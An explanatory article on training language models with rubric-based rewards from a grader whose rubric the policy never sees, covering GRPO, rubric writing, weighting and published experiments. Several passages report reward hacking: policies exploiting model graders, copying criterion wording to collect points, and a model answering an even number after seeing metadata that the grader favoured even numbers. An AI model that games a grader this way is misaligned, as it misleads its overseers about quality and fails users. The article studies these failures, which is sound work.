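# Training language models on feedback from an evaluator with a private rubric

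## How a model learns from graded outputs, and what makes a rubric private

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first set the weights by having the model predict vast amounts of existing text. They then adjust the weights further so that the model gives better answers, which requires some measure of how good an answer is. One way to measure this is to have a second language model grade the answers against a written list of criteria. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) dates the growth of AI feedback in training to late 2024 and 2025.

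The model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions, which here are tokens. The model that grades its outputs is the evaluator, though researchers also call it a judge, grader or verifier. The evaluator grades against a list called a rubric, and each item on the list is a criterion. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, add that an evaluator should be able to check each criterion independently of the others. A rubric is private when the evaluator has it and the policy does not. The main doubt about this arrangement is whether a policy that scores higher on such a rubric has improved in the way people wanted.

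### One question and its rubric

A medical question from Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, can serve as the example. A 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg has severe metabolic acidosis, meaning that his blood is dangerously acidic. How much sodium bicarbonate should he receive in the first four hours? A standard formula multiplies his base deficit (40) by his weight (65) and by 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq). The reference answer that comes with the question recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is itself a risk. The researchers had the model GPT-4o write a rubric for each of their medical questions, and this one received seven criteria:

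| Criterion, in short | Weight |
|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | 5 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 |
| Shows the calculation that leads to 780 mEq | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values accurately | 3 |
| Says that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | 2 |
| Fault: leaves out the risks of rapid overcorrection | −1 |

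Training then repeats four steps.

1. The policy receives the question and nothing else.
2. It writes several answers. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 per question, with enough randomness that the answers differed.
3. The evaluator receives the question, one of the answers and the rubric. Its judgments become a single number, the reward.
4. An algorithm changes the policy's weights so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more probable.

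The evaluator's weights usually stay fixed. It can also return a written critique of the answer, but learning from words requires a different method from learning from a number. When the feedback is only a number, the policy gets no explanation. An answer that prescribes the full 780 mEq loses points, and the only result is a small change in the policy's weights.

### From a grade to changed weights

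Step four is reinforcement learning. The policy produces its own attempts, and the reward determines which of them training makes more probable. In the more familiar method, training on examples, a developer instead supplies the answer that the algorithm makes more probable.

A reward means little by itself. A score of 0.6 out of 1 may be poor on an easy question and excellent on a hard one, so the algorithm needs a baseline. An older and widely used method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), gets one from a second neural network, typically about as large as the policy, which learns to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It drops the second network and takes as its baseline the average reward of several answers to the same question. How far an answer lies above or below that average is its advantage:

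advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the bicarbonate question and they earn 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.29, so the advantages are roughly +1.4, +0.3, −0.3 and −1.4. The algorithm makes the first two answers more probable and the last two less probable, even though the answer that earned 0.4 met some of the criteria. If the other three had each earned 0.1, the algorithm would have made that answer more probable.

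Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. This is crude because a mistaken sentence in a good answer becomes more probable along with the rest. Ideally, over many samples, such a sentence also appears in bad answers and the effects cancel. GRPO also discourages large changes to the policy. It caps how much a single update can gain from shifting an answer's probability, and it adds a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a reference model, often the model it started as.

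Training this way requires a lot of grading. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) used 64 questions per update and 32 answers per question, so the evaluator had to grade 2,048 answers for each update to the model's weights. Calls to the evaluator took up most of their training time.

GRPO also learns nothing from a question when all the answers in a group earn the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. This happens often on hard problems with all-or-nothing marking, where every attempt fails. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a variant called DAPO that discards questions with no successful attempts. A rubric can instead distinguish between failed attempts by giving partial credit. If the only test were the 150 mEq dose, sixteen wrong doses would all score zero, but under the rubric the answer that applied the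 formula scores higher than the rest. Bhattarai and colleagues argue that this ordering matters most early in training, when nearly every answer is flawed. Their argument assumes that the partial credit goes to things that matter, but a rubric can just as easily rank bad answers by something trivial.

### Why a sum needs no rubric and a research plan does

A short program can grade the outputs for some tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model of that name, describes the best-known case. The developers had the model put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a box, and a rule compared that answer with the known solution. For programming problems, they ran the model's code against test cases. They also gave an equally weighted reward for following the required format. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, the share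 of problems the model solved at the first attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The same developers chose not to use neural networks to grade reasoning tasks, because they had seen policies exploit such graders during long training. For general requests, they had no rule to apply, so they used networks that imitate preferences between answers. They used that part of the reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because they had found that using it for longer could lead to reward hacking, where the reward rises without a matching gain in quality.

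Automatic checking works well, but only for a limited range of tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) says it requires a verifiable correct answer. Wolfe's plain-language overview, *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, points out that the strictness that makes these checks reliable also confines them to tasks with clear-cut answers.

The bicarbonate question asks for a number, but a program can't grade the answer well by checking for one. A program that looked for 780 would reward a dangerous instruction. One that looked for 150 would give full marks to the bare figure, with no reasoning or warning, and no marks to a careful answer that gave a sensible range. Advice and essays are even less likely to have one right answer. A research plan can be tested by carrying out the research, but Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*,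 note that this is slow and expensive, and that in medicine trial and error raises ethical problems. They had an evaluator criticise the written plan instead, much as a supervisor does before a student starts the experiments.

Gunjal and colleagues point out that an exact-answer check is formally a rubric with one criterion. The bicarbonate question has seven criteria, and most of them require judgment, so the grader has to be a language model.

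### What "private" means

A rubric is private if, during training, the evaluator has it when grading an answer but the policy's prompt does not contain it when the policy writes that answer. The policy produces an answer *y* from the question *x* alone, while the reward depends on *x*, *y* and the rubric *R*.

Bhattarai and colleagues describe this division most explicitly. Their policy gets a scientific question, while their evaluator also gets the answer, the rubric and the passage from which another model derived the question. This makes the evaluator, in their words, "an examiner with an answer key". Machine-learning researchers call such material privileged information because the teacher or grader has it during training but the model must answer without it. A more recent paper, *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), describes the same division, with no criteria in the policy's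 input. The judge's prompt in that paper also omits how many points each criterion carries.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tests a policy with and without access to the rubric. During training, the policy sees only the question, so the rubric is private. For a separate measurement, the same model answers the same question with the rubric in its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's request. Some methods make the rubric visible during training. Bhattarai and colleagues mention one, by Zhou and colleagues, in which the checklist guides the policy's attempts as well as their grading.

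A rubric can be private in this sense without being secret. The developers know the rubric and often commissioned it. The public may know it too. Gunjal and colleagues released theirs, so anyone can look up what an answer to the bicarbonate question had to contain. A later model could come across a published rubric in its pretraining text, and the rubric would still count as private under this definition, though that model might already know much of what it contains.

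The criteria in a private rubric can also repeat what the policy has already been told. Goel and colleagues print a ten-item rubric for one research goal. The first five items restate requirements in the goal, and the other five check for features that a good plan needs but the goal doesn't mention. The policy lacks only the information in those last five items, and it can learn that information only through the rewards.

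### Three things "self-improving" can mean

Some of these methods are called self-improvement, a term that covers quite different arrangements. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between models that learn from demonstrations they generate and models that learn from evaluations they generate. For rubrics, it also matters who wrote the criteria.

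A copy of the policy can grade its outputs. Goel and colleagues froze a copy of their starting model, gave it the rubrics and had it grade the version in training. For the bicarbonate question, the copy would check whether the answer recommends about 150 mEq, a figure it gets from the rubric and might never have produced unaided. The method is only partly self-grading, because the grader does not improve and other models derived the criteria from published research papers.

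A policy may also write its own criteria, such as that an answer about bicarbonate should mention overcorrection. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe systems that revise their rubrics as the policy changes. They warn of feedback loops and drifting criteria, and the warning seems right because less in such a system comes from outside it.

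The remaining sense needs no score. The model drafts an answer that prescribes 780 mEq, criticises the draft, and rewrites it with the smaller dose. The developers then train the model to give the rewritten answer straight away.

This last method goes back to *Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic. They wrote roughly ten principles, which they say they chose in a fairly ad hoc way, and asked a model to criticise and revise its replies to harmful requests, using a randomly drawn principle each round. In one example the model first helps a user break into a neighbour's wifi, and the revised reply refuses and explains why. The principle is in the model's prompt during revision, so it is not private at that stage. The fine-tuning data then pairs the original request with the revised reply and leaves out the principle. In a second stage, a model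 judged which of two replies better fitted a principle. The researchers trained another network to predict those judgments and used its scores as the reward.

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, January 2024) describes a single model that both wrote answers and graded them. It used a fixed five-point scheme, written by people, that awarded points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. For each new prompt the model, a version of Llama 2 70B, wrote four answers and was trained towards the one it scored highest and away from the one it scored lowest. Because the same network wrote and graded the answers, training also changed the judge. Over two such rounds, the model's agreement with human rankings of answer pairs rose from 78.7% to 81.7%, and its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. Its answers also more than doubled in length,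 and the researchers acknowledged that this may explain part of the gain, since longer answers tend to get higher marks. The model improved less in mathematics and reasoning than in other areas.

Both projects applied one short list to every prompt. Shan and Shao treat such a list and a modern rubric, which fits only one prompt, as the same kind of object at different levels of detail. Anthropic's principles would have applied to both the wifi request and the bicarbonate question. The seven criteria in the table apply only to the bicarbonate question, so a training set of 20,000 questions needs 20,000 such lists.

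## From a written rubric to a training score

Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria for HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of 5,000 health conversations. But few research groups could pay experts to write 20,000 rubrics, so a language model writes most of the rubrics used for training. Its rubrics depend on the material it is given, which may be a reference answer, a source document or comments from past reviewers.

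### Where the criteria come from

Experts are the obvious source of rubric criteria. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a policy on instruction-following prompts from a set of 402, each with about seven yes-or-no criteria that experts had curated. Grading cost about $12 for 50 training steps. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the last two. The policy improved most on criteria about style, phrasing and format, and still failed some about content and facts. Training on a criterion can only reinforce behavior that the policy already sometimes produces, even if an expert wrote the criterion.

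Gunjal and colleagues had a model write each rubric from a question and its reference answer. They asked for 7 to 20 items, each with a short title, a one-sentence description and a weight. An item could be essential (weight 5), important (3 or 4), optional (1 or 2) or a pitfall (−1 or −2). Every item had to be self-contained so that a reader with no medical training could check it, which is why the bicarbonate rubric spells out the formula and the dose. The medical rubrics averaged 7.5 items, so the model usually stayed close to the minimum. Each rubric also reflects the judgment calls in its reference answer. If another doctor would reasonably start with 200 mEq, an answer with that dose could still lose five points.

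A document can supply the question as well as the criteria. *ARES* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) started from web pages and PDFs of the kind used in pretraining. A model read each document and wrote a question, a reference answer and a weighted rubric in one pass. It wrote for a particular reader, so one medical article could produce a question for a clinician and another for a family caregiver. Further checks removed questions that made no sense without the document and answers that departed from it. About 100 million tokens of text produced 101,847 questions with roughly 11 criteria each, and 26% of the criteria were negative. Goel and colleagues used research papers in a similar way.

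A reference answer or a document shows what a good answer contains, but not how a particular policy tends to go wrong. Chen and colleagues therefore separate criteria drawn from observed model behaviour from those drawn from the task or outside knowledge. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) belongs in the first group because it derives its criteria by comparing pairs of answers.

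### Recovering criteria from reviewers' comments

Many experts have never written a rubric but have left years of comments on other people's drafts. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) tried to infer the standards behind such comments. Their data consists of documents with each comment attached to a particular passage.

The method treats a rubric as a hypothesis about the reviewer and tests it by prediction:

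1. A model reads the training comments and drafts a rubric. Each criterion states when it applies, what concern to raise and where its boundaries lie, and includes examples.
2. A model receives a document, a passage and the rubric. It predicts the reviewer's comment and lists the criteria it used.
3. A judge compares the prediction with the real comment, scores the match from 0 to 10 and explains the score.
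4. Another model revises the rubric in light of the mismatches. It can add a missing concern, split a criterion that is too broad or merge duplicates.

The researchers ran ten rounds of this and kept the rubric that did best on separate validation documents. For research proposals, the first draft had five criteria, such as missing citations and overly broad research questions. The final version had nine. The additions included one for literature reviews that list papers without comparing them and one for things the reviewer tended to praise.

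Across nine tasks, the average score for matching the real comments was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first draft and 4.93 after refinement. It was 3.97 when the model had three similar past comments instead of a rubric. Most of the benefit came from the first draft, and ten rounds of refinement added about a quarter of a point.

The averages make the method look somewhat better than it is. Only two of the nine tasks used comments from real reviewers, and the gains on those were modest. Scores rose from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals, where repeated runs without a rubric varied by about 0.6, and from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays. In the other seven tasks, a language model wrote the documents and based the comments on an existing rubric. The largest gain, from 1.18 to 7.43, was on one of these, a cybersecurity task. Recovering a rubric from comments based on it is presumably easier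 than recovering a human reviewer's habits.

Yoshida and colleagues also used the rubrics to improve documents. Over three rounds of revision, a model with no rubric satisfied 3.41 more items of a reference rubric than the original draft, compared with 4.03 more using the first learned rubric and 4.30 more using the refined one. The rubrics did not help on the education task. The experiment shows that comments can yield a usable rubric. It does not test whether a policy would learn well from a rubric it can't see, because the model could read the rubric as it revised and its weights never changed.

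### One list for every prompt or one for each

The rubrics from reviewers' comments each cover a whole type of document. Gunjal and colleagues tested a broader one that applied the same four criteria to every prompt: the answer should be correct, complete, concise and useful in practice.

Such a list takes little work to write, and its authors can examine every word, but the evaluator must supply all the knowledge. To apply "correct" to the bicarbonate question, the evaluator has to work out that 780 mEq is dangerous as a first dose. With the criterion "recommends about 150 mEq", it only has to check whether the answer gives that figure. This helps a weak evaluator most, provided the figure is right. But nobody is likely to read all 20,000 rubrics, and if one contains a mistake, the policy earns points for repeating it.

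### Marking and adding up

Once the rubric is written, the evaluator marks each criterion met or unmet. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), the evaluator marks one criterion per call and briefly justifies each mark. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a single call for the whole list. For sixteen answers to the bicarbonate question, the first method takes 112 calls and the second takes 16.

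An ordinary program then combines the marks. A simple weighted average works if every criterion describes something good. Mahmoud and colleagues give a version that also handles faults:

reward = (weights of positive criteria met + absolute weights of negative criteria avoided) ÷ sum of all absolute weights

The result always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a rubric has three positive criteria with weights 3, 2 and 1, and one pitfall with weight −2. The absolute weights add up to 8. The policy writes four outputs:

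| Output | Positive criteria met | Pitfall | Points out of 8 | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First and third | Avoided | 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 | 0.75 | +1 |
| B | First and second | Committed | 3 + 2 = 5 | 0.625 | −1 |
| C | All three | Committed | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | 0.75 | +1 |
| D | First | Avoided | 3 + 2 = 5 | 0.625 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.6875, and each output's reward is one standard deviation (0.0625) above or below it, so the advantages are +1 and −1. Training therefore reinforces C as strongly as A, even though C commits the pitfall. It also discourages D, which avoids the pitfall, as strongly as B, which commits it.

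The update also trains the policy to satisfy the third criterion, the least important item on the list, because nothing else separates A and C from B and D. All four outputs meet the first criterion. One reinforced output and one discouraged output meet the second, and one of each commits the pitfall.

The tie arises because the second criterion adds exactly as many points as the pitfall subtracts. With a pitfall weight of −3, A would score 0.78 and C 0.67. Any fixed set of weights allows some trades of this kind, because a sum discards the pattern of marks. Some researchers have replaced the sum. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* uses the pattern as evidence of quality, and *MatrixReward* (2026) measures how close an answer's marks come to the best and worst in its group.

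Another common formula subtracts the weights of any faults and divides by the positive weights alone. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives this formula with negative scores raised to 0. In the example, A and C now score 4/6, and B and D score 3/6. This changes the rewards but not the advantages, because GRPO subtracts the group average and divides by the spread. The choice of formula matters only for very poor outputs. An output that meets none of the positive criteria and commits the pitfall would score −2/6, but the cut-off raises this to 0, the same score it would get if it avoided the pitfall. The pitfall may therefore carry no penalty for a weak policy. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), which grades research reports, leaves such scores negative and so keeps the difference.

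Pitfalls can also cause a simpler mistake, because a criterion that describes a fault is "met" when the answer has that fault. Gunjal and colleagues write that they phrased pitfalls positively, as in "avoids misinformation", and gave them a positive weight in training. But they instructed the rubric-writing model to begin each pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and the bicarbonate pitfall follows that pattern by describing an answer that leaves out the risks of overcorrection. With a positive weight, that wording would lead an evaluator that takes it literally to reward the omission.

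### Different outputs, equal scores

GRPO gets no training signal from a group of outputs that all earn the same reward, even if the outputs differ. If the policy had written two outputs like A and two like C, all four would have scored 0.75, and the update would not have favored the two that avoid the pitfall over the two that commit it.

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) points out that training needs a spread of scores within the group. A fixed rubric produces less spread as the policy improves, because more answers already meet the criteria. A policy can therefore score highly but stop learning from a rubric well before its answers are as good as they could be.

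*ConRub-Med* (2026) breaks exact ties by comparing answers directly. When all eight answers to a medical question earn the same reward, the method divides them into four pairs, and the judge compares each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If the same answer wins both times, it gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1. Otherwise, both get zero. The judge may count clear medical errors that no criterion covers, so some information from outside the rubric enters the training signal.

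### What the weights do

The real bicarbonate rubric shows how much the reward can depend on the weights. Its absolute weights add up to 23. Suppose one answer applies the formula, shows the calculation, uses the patient's figures and notes the severe acidosis, but then prescribes the full 780 mEq without a warning. Going by the short descriptions in the first section's table, it earns 5 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 13 points, a reward of 0.57. A second answer only recommends 150 mEq over four hours and explains that faster correction is risky. It earns 5 + 4 + 1 = 10 points, a reward of 0.43, so the dangerous answer scores higher. In its full wording, the calculation criterion also requires the answer to note the reduced dose. A strict evaluator would therefore withhold those three points from the dangerous answer, and the two would tie.

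For training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced these weights with one value per category: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. If the evaluator reads the pitfall as intended, the two answers then score 0.51 and 0.49. This is an improvement, but the answers are still ranked in the wrong order. An answer that lacks an essential item was supposed to be invalid, and no weighted sum of this kind can express that.

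*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) points out that when every criterion has the same weight, several minor criteria can outweigh an essential one, and overlapping criteria reward the same quality more than once. Negative criteria need to be weighted with particular care because rubrics usually contain few of them. A reweighting prompt in *Eat Your Precision* (2026) instructs the model to make the penalty for a violation at least as large as the score the answer could gain by adding more content.

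Experts may also misjudge the weights. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined rubrics that human experts had written for two benchmarks of AI agents. A panel of five expert personas, simulated by GPT-5.5, voted on whether each criterion was essential to the task. In 10 of 48 rubrics, the criteria that the panel judged less essential carried more points. This shows that a language model and the human experts often disagreed about what mattered, and the human experts may sometimes have been right.

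There is little direct evidence that better weights produce much better policies. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the category labels from their rubrics, the trained policy scored 38.8% on HealthBench, against 37.2% with the labels. *RUBAS* (2026), a study of training agents to act safely, compared weights that the judge chose for each task with one fixed set for all tasks. The fixed weights scored 0.1 to 3.0 points higher on safety across three models, and usefulness changed by no more than a point. The choice of criteria may matter more, since Gunjal and colleagues' score fell to 34.9% when they kept only the essential criteria.

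In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the written weights might matter less than they seem to because a criterion's influence also depends on how well the evaluator can detect it. They define a criterion's gain as its average score in answers that truly meet it minus its average score in answers that don't. For yes-or-no marks, this is the share of met cases that the evaluator marks as met, minus the share of unmet cases that it also marks as met. The criterion's effective weight is its written weight times its gain.

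Suppose a subtle safety criterion has weight 3, but the evaluator marks it met in 60% of the answers that meet it and in 30% of those that don't. Its gain is the difference, 0.3, so its effective weight is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. A formatting criterion with weight 1 that the evaluator nearly always judges correctly might have an effective weight of 0.95, and would then count for more than the safety criterion. Fan and colleagues, using the small model Mistral-7B as judge, found an average gain of 0.71 for yes-or-no marks, with a standard deviation of about 0.37, so differences this large are realistic.

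Rescaling the scores to give every criterion the same gain made the rankings worse when Fan and colleagues tried it with the judge's confidence scores, using the true labels to measure the gains. The share of groups in perfect order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Part of the reason is that dividing by a small gain also magnifies the noise in that criterion's scores. If the evaluator can barely tell whether an answer meets a criterion, giving that criterion more weight mostly adds error.

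### One score for the whole list

The evaluator can also combine the criteria itself. It reads the question, the answer and the full rubric, then returns a single rating from 1 to 10, with no formula determining how the criteria trade off. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, and they call the weighted sum explicit aggregation.

An evaluator working this way could treat the full 780 mEq as disqualifying, no matter how neat the arithmetic is. It could also avoid counting two overlapping criteria twice. But nobody can see how it arrived at a 6, whereas a weighted sum leaves a record of marks that a developer can inspect for mistakes. Ratings are also coarse. With sixteen answers and ten possible values, some answers must tie.

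### The *Rubrics as Rewards* experiments

Gunjal and colleagues compared both methods with simpler rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with about seven billion weights, separately on medical and science prompts, using about 20,000 of each. The evaluator was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. In the simplest arrangement, it rated each answer from 1 to 10 with no rubric or reference answer. In the second, it rated the answer against a reference answer. The third used the four generic criteria. The last two used a prompt-specific rubric. In one, the reward was a weighted sum over the rubric, and in the other, the evaluator read the rubric and gave one overall rating.

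The overall rating with a prompt-specific rubric worked best. Compared with direct rating, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. For an earlier version of the work, Scale AI, the company behind it, reported a 28% gain on HealthBench, from 0.249 to 0.319, or seven points out of a hundred. The overall rating with a rubric was slightly better than rating against a reference answer.

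The smaller gain is in some ways more convincing. A multiple-choice answer is right or wrong regardless of how the evaluator would grade it, so the 7% can't come from answers that merely look good to a grader. On HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini graded the policies both during training and afterward. The physicians' criteria were different from the training rubrics, but if the policy had learned to exploit a bias in GPT-4o-mini's grading, that could have raised both the training and HealthBench scores.

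A second experiment compared sources of rubrics. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Direct rating, no rubric or reference | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

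A reference answer alone and a rubric alone each added about eight points to direct rating. Using the reference to write the rubric added another four. In the table, the weakest rubric method beat rating against a reference by 0.3 points, which is too small to mean much, though the researchers call the improvement significant. In another comparison, rubrics written by the model o3-mini without references scored 32.4% rather than 32.0%.

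The same caution applies to the finding that model-written rubrics beat human-written ones by 1.1 points, so it is safer to conclude that the two did about equally well. The choice of model also mattered. Without reference answers, rubrics from GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, close to the result for human-written rubrics, while rubrics from five other models led to scores between 31.1% and 32.7%.

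Rubrics also improved the trained policy's score with the researchers' other evaluators, but by varying amounts. With the smallest evaluator, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, the policy scored 26.7% with a rubric and 22.0% without. With a Qwen model twice that size, it scored 25.0% with a rubric and 24.9% without.

The generic list did worse than the prompt-specific rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues explained that four general criteria can't cover a prompt's particular requirements and typical mistakes, and concluded that effective training needs a separate rubric for each prompt.

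### Where later work agrees and where it doesn't

Li and colleagues tested that conclusion on a different policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, with a larger evaluator, Qwen3-32B. They trained on the same questions with each of four rewards and averaged the results over seven benchmarks. Prompt-specific rubrics scored highest (52.7), followed by a generic rubric (51.8), direct rating (49.5) and comparison with a reference answer (46.3).

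On HealthBench, however, where Gunjal and colleagues reported their largest gain, the prompt-specific rubrics came last. Comparison with a reference scored 50.1, the generic rubric 46.0, direct rating without a rubric 44.4 and the prompt-specific rubrics 41.5. The prompt-specific rubrics lead overall because of IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions about things like length and format. They scored 54.9 there, and the generic rubric scored 45.7. Without IFEval, the generic rubric has the higher average, 52.8 to 52.3.

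The two experiments differ in too many ways to say exactly why. Only about 14% of Li and colleagues' questions were medical, and their rubrics came from general web documents. Their explanation is that broad criteria are enough when a benchmark rewards broad qualities, while specific rubrics help when requirements vary a lot from prompt to prompt. The IFEval result fits this explanation. At the least, whether each prompt needs its own rubric depends on the task.

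The value of a reference answer has held up better. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) applied the *Rubrics as Rewards* method to virtual try-on, where a model edits a photograph to show the person wearing a different garment. This task has no ideal picture to base a rubric on. A reward that counted visible errors did better than the rubric-based reward on every measure and needed half as many calls to the judge.

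Later work also supports using one overall rating rather than a weighted sum. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, policies trained on weighted sums of medical criteria got worse at meeting separate criteria from physicians. Using one overall rating based on the same medical criteria recovered nearly 40% of that loss.

The most serious qualification is that GPT-4o-mini, which supplied both the rewards and the HealthBench grades in *Rubrics as Rewards*, makes grading errors. Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, compared its marks with the majority verdict of three much stronger models. It agreed on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. It gave undeserved credit more often than it missed deserved credit, especially in science, where it wrongly marked criteria as met in about 20% of cases. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority 92% of the time in both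 fields. The 31% gain in *Rubrics as Rewards* may therefore include some credit that a stronger evaluator would not have given.

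## What hiding the rubric from the model achieves

The quickest way to make a model satisfy a rubric is to put the rubric in its prompt. Given the seven bicarbonate criteria, even a weak model would probably recommend about 150 mEq and mention overcorrection. Developers who keep the rubric private during training give up this help for three reasons. Users won't supply a rubric later, a policy that can read the criteria may just repeat them, and an evaluator that knows more than the policy can teach it even if the evaluator is no more capable. The evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

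### Practising without a checklist

A user who asks about acidosis doesn't provide a rubric. A model that always saw one during training could learn to work through a list of criteria but still be poor at deciding which criteria belong on it.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, made a comparison that tests this. They trained two versions of the seven-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 with rubric-based rewards and varied how much of the rubric the policy saw. The "instruct" version had already learned to follow instructions, and the base version had not. These are their scores on 500 held-out HealthBench conversations:

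| Criteria in the policy's prompt during training | Instruct version | Base version |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 23.4 | 8.5 |
| All of them, throughout | 36.8 | 21.7 |
| None | 52.0 | 42.0 |
| Some at first, then none | 56.4 | 46.3 |

On open-ended medical questions, hiding the rubric beat showing it by 15 points for one version of the model and 20 for the other. With the instruct version, hiding it also gave better results on all seven other benchmarks. With the base version, the policy that always saw the rubric did better on three of the eight benchmarks. One of these was MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, where it scored 60.3 and the policy that never saw the rubric scored 48.2, which was worse than before training. So the advantage of hiding the rubric looks large for open-ended medical questions and less dependable elsewhere.

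The best HealthBench results came from showing the model part of the rubric. Scores can only reinforce what a model already sometimes does, so Zhou and colleagues put some of the criteria in the prompt early in training.

Within each group of answers, the prompt for the first contains every criterion, the prompt for the last contains none, and the number falls in even steps between them. With eight answers, the prompts for the bicarbonate rubric would contain 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 criteria. All these numbers are also multiplied by a second factor, which falls as training proceeds. With the settings that Zhou and colleagues chose, this factor is still above 0.99 when training is 16% complete and below 0.01 at 24%, so the rubric is private for roughly the last three quarters of training.

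One detail of the update matters here. When the algorithm adjusts the weights, it uses the probability of each answer given the question alone, even if the policy wrote that answer with criteria in its prompt. A good answer written with hints thus becomes more probable as a response to the bare question. (A rubric can also guide training token by token, as context for a copy of the policy that acts as teacher, an approach that *CoCA* (2026) describes.)

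Fading the hints more gradually worked less well, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that the policy came to depend on them. Early hints also helped much less than hiding the rubric did. For the instruct version, they added 4.4 points over a fully private rubric. That gain shrank to 1.4 points when the policy had first trained on answers that GPT-4.1 wrote with the criteria available, and for the base version it became a loss of 1.1 points. The hints seem mainly to help a policy find answers it would not otherwise try, and good examples can do much the same.

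### Repeating the criteria back

A policy that can see how an evaluator will grade it may focus on the grading criteria and neglect the request. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked a late training checkpoint of an OpenAI model for a random odd number. The prompt also contained what looked like a stray block of metadata, which revealed that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. This single example doesn't show how often models do this, but a visible rubric creates the same incentive whenever its criteria differ from the user's request.

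Even when they agree, a policy can copy the wording of a criterion without doing what it requires. One of the research goals that Goel and colleagues set aside for testing is to build a system that rewrites the documentation of software tools so that language models can use the tools better. One criterion is that the system must be fully automated. A policy with that criterion in its prompt could write "the framework is fully automated" just to try to earn the point.

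Hiding the rubric doesn't prevent this trick, because the goal itself also calls for full automation. It helps with criteria that the goal leaves out, such as a rule for deciding when to stop revising the documentation. The policy has to include such a rule without being told to in order to earn that point. For criteria that the goal does state, Goel and colleagues rely on stricter grading. Their evaluator also has seven general guidelines, one of which rules out claims to have handled something without explaining how.

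### Why the evaluator needn't be the better model

Recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one, a difference that researchers call the generator-verifier gap. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, found a way to measure it. A model writes N stories for the same prompt, compares every pair and picks the story that wins most often. Then

gap = average quality of the picked stories − average quality of single stories

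Motwani and colleagues tested two sizes of the Qwen3 model, with about four and eight billion weights. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, judged the stories' quality. To pick from eight stories, the model makes 28 comparisons. The stories it picked beat single ones more than half the time, even when it had only two to pick from (N = 2). The advantage grew with N and was larger for the bigger model at every N.

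This fairly modest result shows that the models ranked their own stories better than chance, by GPT-5.2's standards. It doesn't show that judging stories is easy, but GRPO doesn't need much more because it only compares answers within a group. Motwani and colleagues then trained the smaller model with a frozen copy of itself as the judge, adding a new criterion every 100 steps. In a human evaluation, the trained model's stories won 70.5% of comparisons with the original's. When they trained with a fixed rubric instead, the reward rose almost to its maximum, but the win rate didn't consistently improve.

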